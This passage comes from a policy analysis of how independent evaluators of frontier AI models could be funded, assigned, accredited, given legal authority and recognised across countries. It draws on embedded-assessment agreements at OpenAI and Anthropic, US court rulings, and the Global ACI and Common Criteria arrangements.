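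METR did use its freedom to disagree with Anthropic, which is some evidence of independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the acceleration study still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, however. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. An accreditor allowed to read the unredacted evidence would help, but could not replace publication.

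By contrast, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Accenture has built part of its business on Anthropic's products, so a bad finding could embarrass both companies. Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but the law is unclear on whether this kind of partnership counts.

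OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the agreements.

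| Evaluator and developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June | GPT-5.6 Sol through an online interface, including its raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Six staff with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can redact, and METR can disclose whether that affected its findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
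| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six staff for four months, with agreed limits on what they can see | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers the cost of computing and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a useful rule for an accreditor to copy because it makes a developer's refusal of a reasonable request public.

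The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more worrying, because a developer may keep its most capable model for its own use. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also appeal to it over access or redactions. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment. An outside accreditor that could read the same findings would give Transluce a safer place to appeal.

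NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but also concludes that the access falls short of what Altman promised. Anthropic's terms are more generous, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. A contract with an accredited evaluator could require the developer to give notice and publish its reasons before ending the evaluator's access early.

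### Why a ban on result-dependent fees is not enough

California's SB 813 and the Illinois law both forbid developers to make payment depend on an audit's result. An accreditor can check compliance by reading the contract. But the ban doesn't stop an evaluator from favoring a developer in the hope of being hired again.

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1 million for a yearly audit and normally renews the contract with 90% probability. The evaluator can expect nine more contracts, because 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9. If an honest but harsh report would cut the chance of the next renewal to 60%, the evaluator can expect only six. The report would cost it $3 million in expected income, even though no fee depends on the results.

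Limiting evaluators to three years with each client would help. After the first audit, an evaluator could then expect 1.71 more contracts if it were lenient and 1.14 if it were harsh, so honesty would cost it $570,000. That cost would fall to zero if someone other than the developer assigned evaluators and ignored the developer's wishes. These figures are invented, but they show why the ban is a minimum and why control over the next contract matters more.

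### Pooled funds and neutral assignment

Under the plan published in Tech Policy Press, each leading developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. The plan's estimate for 2025 was $10–50 million per company. Six companies would provide $60–300 million a year, enough for at least 60 audits at $1 million each. Finding enough competent evaluators for that many audits would be harder than raising the money.

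The fund would also select the assessors and rotate them. Without that power, pooling fees would make little difference, because a developer could still drop an evaluator it disliked. Under the proposal, however, the Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. The Forum's members are the companies that need assessing, so it should have no say in assignments once the fund exists. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that also combines pooled fees with neutral assignment, but it would depend on voluntary contributions from companies.

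Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues instead for a competitive market in which licensed verifiers serve the developers that opt in. Competition could make evaluators faster and encourage them to build better tools, but it would also reward leniency if developers chose their own evaluators. An accreditor could keep some of the benefits by giving more assignments to the evaluators that perform best in proficiency tests.

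Developers can reasonably object that random assignment might give a biological risk review to a hacking specialist. Drawing only from evaluators accredited for that type of review would solve this. Even if only two are accredited for biology, the developer can't choose the more lenient one.

Confidentiality is harder to deal with. A developer would have to open its systems to an evaluator that it had not chosen and that might also work for its competitors. The accreditor could vet evaluators' security before they entered the draw, and a developer could challenge an assignment for a specific reason, such as an earlier leak. Each challenge and its outcome should be public, with sensitive details removed, or developers could use challenges to reject evaluators until they got one they preferred. METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so at least some developers can tolerate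 sharing an evaluator.

Changing evaluators often would also waste time. METR spent more than 11 weeks on its acceleration study at Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. A new evaluator would need to spend some of that time learning how the company works. Assigning an evaluator for three years and then drawing again would be a sensible compromise.

### Ratings and cooling-off periods

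Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. Developers could use the ratings to find a good evaluator or, if they had something to hide, to avoid one. Rating only public reasoning would be unfair to evaluators whose clients had redacted the best evidence. Proficiency tests and inspections of complete files would be a better basis for ratings.

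Cooling-off periods deal with people who change jobs. AB 1405's 12-month ban may be too short for someone who designed the safeguards under review, because those safeguards could still be in use. Even UKAS's two-year rule did not stop a former BBA employee from leading its review after the Grenfell fire. A better rule would bar people from judging their own past work, however long ago they left, and make them wait a fixed period before assessing anything else at that company.

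Longer breaks would make a small pool of experts even smaller. The accreditor could reduce this effect by applying each break only to the individual and the developer they worked for, so a former OpenAI employee could still assess Google during the break. Similarly, new staff who can't yet sell their shares in a developer could stay out of work on that developer until they sell them.

Staff moving from evaluators to developers may be a bigger problem than the reverse, because a prospective employer can offer a tester more than a former one can. An evaluator can forbid its staff to seek a job with the developer during an audit, but it has little control over them once they resign. The developer controls whom it hires, so the audit contract could bar it from recruiting anyone on the audit team for a year.

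### Which accreditor could enforce each remedy

National accreditation bodies check that laboratories are impartial, but they don't normally assign them clients or pool their fees. UKAS could refuse to accredit a laboratory that let a developer edit its conclusions, but it could not order the developer to accept a different laboratory.

| Remedy | National accreditation body | AI safety institute | Purpose-built body |
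|---|---|---|---|
| No result-dependent fees | Can check contracts | Can make this a condition of approval | Can set a rule and, with legal powers, fine evaluators that break it |
| Pooled payment | Would need a separate fund | Would need the government to collect the money | Can run the pool if a law imposes a levy |
| Neutral assignment | Can supply a list of qualified evaluators for somebody else to use | Could assign work, but might favour evaluators that agree with its own tests | Can assign work under published rules |
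| Ratings | Grants or refuses a scope and does not normally rank evaluators | Could rate them by rerunning tests, though some are its rivals | Could rate them from inspections and proficiency tests |
| Cooling-off periods | Can check that the evaluator has and follows a policy | Can require one, and needs another for its own staff | Could ban individuals if the law allows it |
| Freedom to publish | Can withhold accredited status from reports that a developer may veto | Can require it for approval, but ministers may silence the institute itself | Could require a standard contract |

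A separate fund could assign and pay evaluators, which UKAS and ANAB do not do. An evaluator that angered the fund would then keep its accreditation and could complain to a body that did not control its income. A single purpose-built body that accredited, assigned and paid evaluators would be simpler, but evaluators would need a way to appeal its assignment decisions to an outside body.

### The accreditor's own conflicts

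UKAS relies on fees from the organisations it accredits, which looks like the same conflict one level up, but the amounts are much smaller. If a first assessment of an AI laboratory costs about £43,000, a dozen would bring in roughly £516,000, or 1% of UKAS's turnover. Refusing one would cost UKAS less than 0.1% of its turnover. A new body that relied on 20 evaluators paying $250,000 each would lose 5% of its income by expelling one.

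But an accreditor may give way to a customer even when it has little money at stake. UKAS gave way to BRE over a critical report, although no single customer is likely to provide much of UKAS's income. Accreditors also want to avoid appeals, bad publicity and quarrels with people they see every year. An accreditor could guard against this by keeping every draft of an assessment and requiring managers to give written reasons whenever they soften a finding. In the United States, where an evaluator can take its business to another accreditor, applicants should also have to disclose previous refusals.

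A levy on developers would make the accreditor less dependent on evaluators but more dependent on developers. If only six developers paid and they split the levy equally, each would provide about 17% of the budget. The levy should therefore be compulsory, and it should not fall when a developer complains about an evaluator. Developers can also influence the accreditor by lending it experts or deciding when its assessors may watch an audit. They should be able to comment publicly on draft criteria but not vote on them or on any evaluator's case.

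Government money would avoid both commercial conflicts but give ministers influence, as CAISI's experience in 2026 showed. A budget fixed for several years would make it harder to punish the accreditor for one decision.

Companies that sell accredited audits also have an interest in the rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. She wants evaluators to disclose commercial relationships before starting work and undergo independent quality review, and she recommends accreditation where appropriate. Desai discloses in the article that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance.

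She is right about the gap in the accord, and her example of a firm that reviews controls it helped to design is a good reason for a rule. But a requirement that favoured existing accreditations would bring business to Schellman and could exclude a small non-profit that was better at testing models. An accreditor consulting on its criteria could ask each firm which accreditations it holds and which proposed rules it would have trouble meeting. The accreditor could then see which firms were asking for rules that only their competitors would struggle to meet.

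## Giving the accreditor legal authority and public accountability

CREST can refuse to accredit an AI security firm today, and the firm can still sell tests. If Illinois changed its law so that only evaluators with a particular accreditation could audit large developers, a refusal would shut an evaluator out of that work, and a ten-person non-profit might have to close. An accreditor with that much power needs a legal mandate, or the first evaluator it rejects will challenge its authority in court. It also has to be accountable to somebody for its decisions. US courts have limited how Congress can arrange this, including in several 2026 rulings.

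### Where the authority comes from

The government appointed UKAS, but UKAS has no power to forbid unaccredited work. Parliament could change that with one clause in an AI law, allowing only UKAS-accredited evaluators to perform a specified audit. That would be quick, but it would give UKAS control over who can work in the field without any new duty to the public. The government plans to put a regulator above UKAS in construction, which suggests that ministers found appointment alone provided too little oversight.

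An AI safety institute gets its role from its parent department, so AISI could publish a list of approved evaluators without a new law. But developers could ignore the list, and the minister who approved it could scrap it.

A statute takes the longest to enact, but it can set out the accreditor's powers, its duties and the limits on political interference in one text that a court can enforce. A US federal statute must comply with the Constitution, which restricts who can be protected from dismissal and what a private body can decide.

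### Who can dismiss the accreditor's board

In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that two layers of protection from dismissal left the President with too little control over the PCAOB. The SEC could dismiss the board's members only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the President could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause as well. The Court removed the board members' protection but left the board in place, so the SEC can now dismiss them at will. Under this ruling, an AI accreditor could copy the PCAOB's design as long as the agency above it could dismiss its board members at will.

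In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court removed the upper layer of protection at another agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On 29 June 2026, it ruled 6–3 that the Constitution allowed President Trump to dismiss two FTC members without giving any of the reasons the law required. The ruling covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. If the SEC is one of them, a President can replace its commissioners until they agree to replace the PCAOB's board.

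The Court treats issuing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing on the government's behalf as executive power. A federal accreditor that wrote compulsory criteria and revoked licences would almost certainly be exercising that power, so Congress probably couldn't protect its leaders from dismissal. The Court upheld protection for Federal Reserve governors the same day because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI body would lack. Members of a purely advisory panel might still qualify for protection, but their advice wouldn't be binding. The ruling changes little for the FRONTIER Act, which would give licensing to a single Under Secretary whom the President could probably have dismissed even before the ruling.

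An institute's assessors may also be exposed to dismissal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said the ruling could give the President direct control over virtually all federal employees. She was interpreting some broad language in the ruling, and *A President Unbound*, in the California Law Review, lists civil service protections among the questions the Court left open. If those protections fell, a President could fire an assessor who had rejected a favoured evaluator.

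Congress can still control how an agency decides. It can prescribe rulemaking procedures, a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority vote, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the law required four votes, a five-member board split 3–2 between the parties would need at least one vote from the minority party. But these rules can only block decisions. A President who wanted to stop the accreditation of AI evaluators could dismiss two members and leave their seats empty. The statute should therefore keep existing accreditations in force until the board can meet. Otherwise, a political dispute could leave developers with no lawful auditor.

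### Private bodies with public power

Congress could instead give the job to a private organisation, but the courts then ask whether the government keeps enough control over it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private corporation that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that FINRA fined Alpine Securities $2.3 million in March 2022 and ordered its expulsion for allegedly overcharging customers. FINRA later decided that Alpine had disobeyed an order to stop and began a faster process to expel it.

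In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington blocked that expulsion until the SEC had fully reviewed it or Alpine had missed the deadline to seek review, according to the law firm Stradley Ronon. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *DC Circuit Review* explains that the court acted because an expelled broker has to close its business, which a later victory at the SEC can't undo. The ruling was preliminary and narrow. One of the three judges would have gone further because he thought FINRA used significant government power throughout its proceedings.

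FINRA now waits for SEC review before a fast-track expulsion takes effect, AltsWire reports. In April 2026, a district judge dismissed most of Alpine's remaining claims and ruled that the last one, about jury trials, belonged in an appeals court (Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026)). Alpine planned to appeal.

A private AI accreditor could probably inspect and criticise evaluators under this ruling, but it would be unwise to expel one from legally required work before a government agency had reviewed the case. Waiting for that review is a problem if, say, an evaluator has leaked a model's weights and the accreditor needs to suspend it the same day. It would be safest for a public official to sign the emergency suspension, with a full hearing soon afterwards. The developer could also cut off the evaluator's access under its contract.

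Federal appeals courts disagree about how much enforcement a private body can do. Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit, to make and enforce rules on doping and track safety under the FTC's oversight. In December 2025, the Sixth Circuit upheld the arrangement because the FTC had the final say (Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025)). In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit held the Authority's enforcement power unconstitutional (Bloomberg Law's *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit* (2026)). Later that month, the National HBPA (2026), an association of racehorse owners and trainers, urged the Supreme Court to settle the matter.

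Letting a private accreditor draft rules carries less legal risk. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court approved a private company's role in running a telecommunications fund. According to Legis1's summary of the test, a private party's recommendations must not take effect without an agency's approval, however freely the agency gives it. A private accreditor could therefore write the criteria for AI evaluators and recommend whom to license. The test doesn't guarantee accountability, though, because an official could approve every recommendation unread and still satisfy the Constitution.

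Congress could avoid most of the legal risk by having the private body assess evaluators and a public official sign each licence, refusal and suspension. With a dozen or so evaluators, that official would have time to read every file. States have more freedom to decide who can dismiss a board, because these limits on removal apply to the federal government. California could protect board members from dismissal if its own constitution allowed it.

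### Whether weaker agencies favour private bodies

The Federation of American Scientists memo that proposes a clearinghouse argues that two Supreme Court rulings, *Slaughter* and *Loper Bright* (2024), have made federal agencies less suitable for neutral technical oversight. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The memo concludes that Congress should have agencies oversee private bodies that do the technical work.

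This argument has some merit. A President can't directly fire a private accreditor's employees, and the accreditor can pay its specialists more than the civil service does. If the law required the supervising agency to publish its reasons whenever it overruled the accreditor, a President who wanted to help a friendly evaluator would have to do it in public. By contrast, the White House could simply instruct CAISI not to publish.

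But the horseracing cases show why a private body can't escape presidential control this way. The Sixth Circuit upheld the racing authority because the FTC could overrule it, and the FTC's commissioners lost their protection from removal in *Slaughter*. A private body with real independence from its supervising agency would be easier to challenge in court. If it accepted close supervision, the President could control it through the agency.

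*Loper Bright* doesn't clearly favour private bodies either. If Congress left "demonstrated competence" undefined, a judge would decide what it meant, whether an agency or a private accreditor had applied it. Congress could reduce that risk by expressly authorising the agency to define the term.

A supervised private body is thus a reasonable choice for its hiring and its visible paper trail. It probably won't keep politics out of accreditation, though, unless the accreditor has no government power and relies on customers' trust.

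### The framework the public can't read

When a government makes important rules in private, it can provoke disputes like the one over the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Before that dispute became public, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that only participating companies would see the framework's details. The framework concerns models, not the accreditation of evaluators, but a secret list of criteria for evaluators would raise the same objections.

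In August, a group of senators asked the administration to explain its public process and standards for restricting a model on national security grounds. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked the President to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but argued that showing the rules only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and could let those companies capture the process.

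The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework from two White House offices, the Treasury and part of the Commerce Department (*Complaint*, 2026). The group argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies and so shouldn't expect the public's blind trust. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

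In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Secret criteria for evaluators would also favour those with good contacts in government, who could prepare for the right questions. The senators' suggestion would work well here, with the accreditor publishing the criteria and keeping only the dangerous test material in a classified annex.

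Freedom-of-information requests are a poor substitute for a duty to publish, because they can take months and end in a lawsuit. They may also be useless against a private accreditor, since freedom-of-information laws mainly cover public bodies. A government that gives a private accreditor legal power should write the duty to publish into the accreditor's mandate.

### California's argument over rulemaking

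Publishing criteria lets evaluators prepare, but by then it may be too late to object. In ordinary rulemaking, an agency publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone, explains its choices and can face a challenge in court. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 813, which still included the commission that was later abandoned, did not specify whether the new standards would go through this process. It warned that the standards could be voluntary on paper but work like regulations in practice. The Chamber opposed the bill unless it was amended, so it had other reasons to ask for more procedure. Still, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the point seriously enough to suggest tying adoption of the standards to the state's Administrative Procedure Act.

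An earlier version of the bill authorised formal regulations, according to CalMatters' record, but the enacted text, available on GovBuddy, does not mention rulemaking procedures. The Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria and report its working groups' findings to the legislature, but the bill gives evaluators outside those groups no clear right to comment on drafts. California's general rulemaking law may apply anyway, because it covers most rules that state agencies apply generally. The agency could remove the doubt by announcing that it will follow the ordinary rulemaking process.

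The Chamber's objection matters more than it would for a purely voluntary certification because courts can consider SB 813 audits as evidence. The criteria may therefore affect people who never chose an IVO.

Full rulemaking for every technical change would be too slow for frontier AI. An accreditor could reserve full rulemaking for rules that should last, such as those on independence, minimum access and appeals, and instead allow 30 days of public comment on test methods. If a method turned out to be unsafe or useless, the accreditor could suspend it immediately and take comments afterwards.

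### What a fair scheme needs

Whichever body does the accrediting, its mandate should include six safeguards:

- Public criteria: anyone can read them free of charge, including the rule for combining test results into a decision.
- Comment before adoption: anyone can object to a draft, and the accreditor publishes its response.
- Reasons: a rejected evaluator learns which criterion it failed and on what evidence.
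- Appeal: people who took no part in the decision review it, and the evaluator can go to court if it still disagrees.
- Publication of suspensions: customers can see the date, the work affected and whether an appeal is pending.
- Wide appointment powers: no single politician or industry chooses most of the people in charge.

A rejected evaluator has good reason to appeal, but nobody appeals when the accreditor approves a poor one. An accreditor that wants to avoid disputes will therefore lean towards approval. To balance this, a developer's employees, rival evaluators and members of the public should be able to request a review of an approval, and the accreditor should have to reply in writing. A screening stage could stop competitors from using these requests to wear each other down.

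Publishing suspensions can also do harm. If the imaginary hacking laboratory won its appeal after two months, it might already have lost its clients. The accreditor could publish the suspension immediately, since customers may be relying on the laboratory's reports, but withhold detailed findings until the appeal is decided. It should then publish the result as prominently as the suspension.

Spreading appointments among different officials is difficult. Under the June version of SB 813, California's governor would have chosen five of the commission's seven members. After the advocacy group Encode objected, the bill's author agreed to give one appointment to each house of the legislature. But the same amendments replaced the president of the Board of Accountancy with an accountant chosen by the governor, so the governor would still have chosen four of the seven. Congress can't give itself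 appointments to a federal body with executive power, so its main check would be Senate confirmation.

### How the three options compare

| | Mandate | Openness | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| National accreditation body | UKAS has a government appointment, but only a further law could make its AI accreditation compulsory. In the United States, authorities choose which accreditors to accept | Uses international standards that anyone can buy; a private company may be outside freedom-of-information laws | UKAS has an internal appeal; a law that made accreditation compulsory should add an outside one |
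| AI safety institute | Comes from a minister or department unless a statute adds more | Must answer information requests, but can cite national security, and politicians can stop it from publishing | Needs a separate appeal panel, with cleared members for secret evidence |
| Purpose-built body | As strong as its statute; a private scheme has only the authority its customers give it | A statute can require public drafts, comments and reasons | A statute can provide an internal appeal, agency review and then a court |

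A purpose-built body does best on all three counts if a legislature passes a good statute, but SB 813 shows that much of a good statute can be lost during the legislative process. Until such a law exists, UKAS or ANAB could accredit evaluators for customers who want it, because an evaluator that fails accreditation could still work. If a government made this accreditation compulsory without adding the six safeguards, it would give a private company control over a public duty.

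## Getting accreditation recognised in other countries

A British law that made UKAS accreditation compulsory would have no force in Illinois, where the same developer might need an auditor for the same model. Accreditors in other industries deal with this by agreeing to trust one another's work. Such agreements would be of limited help to an AI evaluator, because the accreditors who sign them can't bind the governments that decide who may carry out a required audit.

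### From a visit in London to a report in Hong Kong

Suppose a company in Hong Kong wants to rely on a report from the imaginary hacking laboratory, which is in London and has UKAS accreditation. Nobody from Hong Kong has ever visited the laboratory. Recognition works in three steps:

1. Assessors from other countries' accreditors examine UKAS against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors. This is called peer evaluation.
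2. If UKAS passes, it signs an arrangement with the other accreditors for the particular activities they examined, such as testing or inspection.
3. The other signatories then treat reports from UKAS-accredited laboratories as equal to those from laboratories they have accredited themselves. HKAS's *FAQ / Information*, from Hong Kong's accreditor, describes such reports as having "the same technical validity".

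UKAS's summary of mutual recognition, "Accredited once, accepted everywhere", is roughly true among accreditors. But equal technical validity means only that accreditors judged two laboratories against the same standard. The laboratories can still get different scores for the same model, particularly if each wrote its own tasks.

An accreditor signs the recognition arrangement separately for each activity. *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement Signatories* (2026) lists Lithuania's accreditor as recognised for testing, calibration and inspection from January 2018, but for management system certification only from July 2019. A signature can also cover only part of an activity. APAC (2021), from the Asia-Pacific accreditors' group, sorts the documents behind the group's arrangement into levels. Below the general standards are documents on applying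 them in one sector, followed by the standards that the accredited organisations themselves work to. If someone wrote a guide to assessing laboratories that test frontier models, it would belong at the sector level.

### ILAC, IAF and their successor

Until the end of 2025, two associations ran the global arrangements. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) dealt mainly with laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) with certifiers. In October 2019 they decided to merge, and the new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), was legally established in October 2024, according to Spain's accreditor, ENAC. It took over both arrangements on 1 January 2026.

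Global ACI had 159 members after a round of admissions in October 2025, according to ILAC. Not all of them are accreditors, since the round included 38 "stakeholder" members as well as 103 full and eight associate members. Most former ILAC and IAF members had joined Global ACI by 14 April 2026, according to NATA's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter to regulators from Global ACI's chair.

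The merger hasn't widened what accreditors recognise. IAF (2025) explained that existing signatories would keep the same scopes. Accredited organisations can also carry on as before, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, ANAB's guidance for its American customers. The main practical change is a new symbol for reports and certificates. UKAS's *Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* reports that members paused its launch in April because introducing it country by country could cause confusion and affect competition between accredited organisations. They were due to discuss it again in October. Global ACI expects the old ILAC and IAF symbols to remain in use until 1 January 2029, or later if necessary.

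Anyone drafting an AI law now should therefore name Global ACI and not its predecessors. The letter to regulators includes a model clause requiring results to come from organisations accredited by a signatory "for the relevant standard and scope". Without the quoted words, a laboratory accredited to test soil could present itself as qualified to test AI models. Illinois could add the clause to its audit duty almost unchanged.

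### What recognition would mean for an AI laboratory

No recognition arrangement appears to exist specifically for frontier AI testing. The Global ACI arrangement covers kinds of organisation such as laboratories, inspection bodies, certifiers and organisations that verify claims, and doesn't list AI evaluators separately. But accreditors can sign the arrangement for testing under ISO/IEC 17025, which is a very broad activity. If UKAS accredited the hacking laboratory under that standard, the arrangement would probably cover the accreditation from the first day.

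Recognition of UKAS accreditation abroad would be convenient, but it should not reassure a foreign customer much. Peer evaluators who had watched UKAS assess food and soil laboratories could vouch for its procedures, but they would have no evidence that its assessors could tell a good hacking task from a bad one. A customer could ask UKAS whether any peer evaluator had observed an assessment of an AI laboratory.

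An accreditor may not have signed the recognition arrangement for other evaluation jobs. Risk review, for example, comes closest to verification and validation under ISO/IEC 17029. Global ACI's arrangement includes that activity, but it is not among the seven for which Lithuania has signed. A risk reviewer accredited in Lithuania could not rely on the arrangement abroad, although a testing laboratory accredited there could.

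The more serious limit is that an accreditor has no legal power to make a regulator accept a foreign report. Under the regional agreement in APAC (2020), members must "promote" the acceptance of one another's accredited reports, and an accreditor can write to a regulator to explain why a foreign report is sound. A public authority can also keep its own shorter list of accreditors, as Florida's environmental laboratory programme does.

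Regulators have some good reasons to be cautious about recognising foreign accreditation, since it can spread one accreditor's mistakes to every country that trusts it. UKAS kept its international status after the insulation failures, so its partners had to keep treating its accreditations as equal to their own. Accreditor-shopping in the United States could also mislead buyers abroad, so evaluators that have been refused accreditation should have to tell foreign customers as well as the next accreditor they apply to.

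### Joint tests by the AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes have their own international group, which knows far more about testing models but has no system of recognition. Members founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

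The network ran three joint tests in its first year. In the first, in November 2024, the institutes recorded how each had tested the same model so they could discuss how differences in method had affected the results. They also ran the model on two software platforms, Moonshot and AISI's Inspect, and debugged the code together. NIST published lessons about how to run such exercises rather than about the model's scores.

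The second test, in February 2025, measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July, tested AI agents, which can plan and use tools, on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The US is not on the participant lists that UK AISI and the Australian government give for these two tests.

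All three aimed to improve shared methods, so they are weak evidence on whether two institutes would reach the same verdict about a model. Checking that would take a different kind of exercise. Laboratories in other fields often compare two results by dividing the difference between them by their combined uncertainty:

Eₙ = |x₁ − x₂| ÷ √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results and U₁ and U₂ are their margins of error. An Eₙ above 1 means that the margins of error don't explain the disagreement. Suppose a London institute scores a model at 36% and a Tokyo institute scores it at 44%, each on its own set of tasks. With 150 tasks each, both margins are about 8 percentage points and Eₙ is 0.7, so the results are compatible. With 600 tasks each, the margins shrink to about 4 points and Eₙ rises to 1.4, so the institutes would have to find out why they disagreed. Two institutes can therefore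 appear to agree only because neither measured precisely enough to show a difference.

Even close agreement among the network's members would not amount to mutual recognition. According to published accounts of the network's work, members don't assess one another's competence before joining and have not committed to accepting one another's findings. They also test models themselves, whereas recognition of accreditation concerns who may vouch for private evaluators.

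Anthropic's refusal to submit a model to AISI in September 2026 shows why governments might want agreements to accept each other's test results. If the UK had agreed to accept American results, it could in principle have relied on CAISI's work. But the US administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so the UK might have had to accept a finding without seeing the basis for it. Any agreement between institutes would need to give each partner the right to see the method and the evidence.

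### The Common Criteria precedent

Governments already have a system for recognising each other's security tests of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The tests follow an international standard called the Common Criteria. A laboratory tests the product, and a national scheme checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, other countries accept that certificate, so the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the whole process in each one.

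Common Criteria India's *International Partners* describes two roles for participants. "Certificate authorizing" participants issue certificates and accept those from others, while "certificate consuming" participants only accept them. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists the US, Sweden and Turkey in the first group and Austria in the second. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, Jordan and Belgium joined as consumers in December 2024, bringing the total to 33. Both roles would be useful in AI, because a country with no model testers of its own could use another's accredited evaluations without first building a laboratory.

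Common Criteria evaluations have seven levels, and higher levels involve a more thorough examination. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, countries in the arrangement normally recognise certificates only up to level 2. They recognise certificates up to level 4 if the product was tested against a "collaborative Protection Profile", a set of security requirements that an international technical group has written for one type of product. Other participants need only treat a level 5 evaluation without such a profile as level 2.

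An AI arrangement would probably need a similar ceiling. Countries might accept one another's capability tests at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, fairly soon, because these tests could follow a common method. Few governments would let a foreign accreditor alone decide who was fit to carry out an AAL-3 audit, which involves deep access to a developer's systems. The drawback is that recognition would begin with the audits that provide the least assurance. As with the protection profiles, countries could raise the ceiling one subject at a time. If several countries agreed on how to test hacking ability, they could recognise more demanding evaluations of it even if they still disagreed about biology tests.

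The other limit is national security, since a government may decline to recognise a product's certificate when it is considering the product for protecting classified information. The Common Criteria text confines the refusal to "that application only", so a ministry could reject a firewall for its secret network while a hospital in the same country continued to rely on the certificate. AI negotiators could copy this wording, but they would find it harder to keep the exception narrow. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks are central to frontier AI evaluation, and governments hold secret information about both. An exception for anything related to national security could therefore exclude the results that other countries most need.

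Frontier AI also changes faster than firewalls do, so an arrangement that took six months to accept each result would be useless. Countries could instead agree in advance to recognise particular evaluators for particular tests, and accept their reports the day they are issued.

### One London evaluator in four jurisdictions

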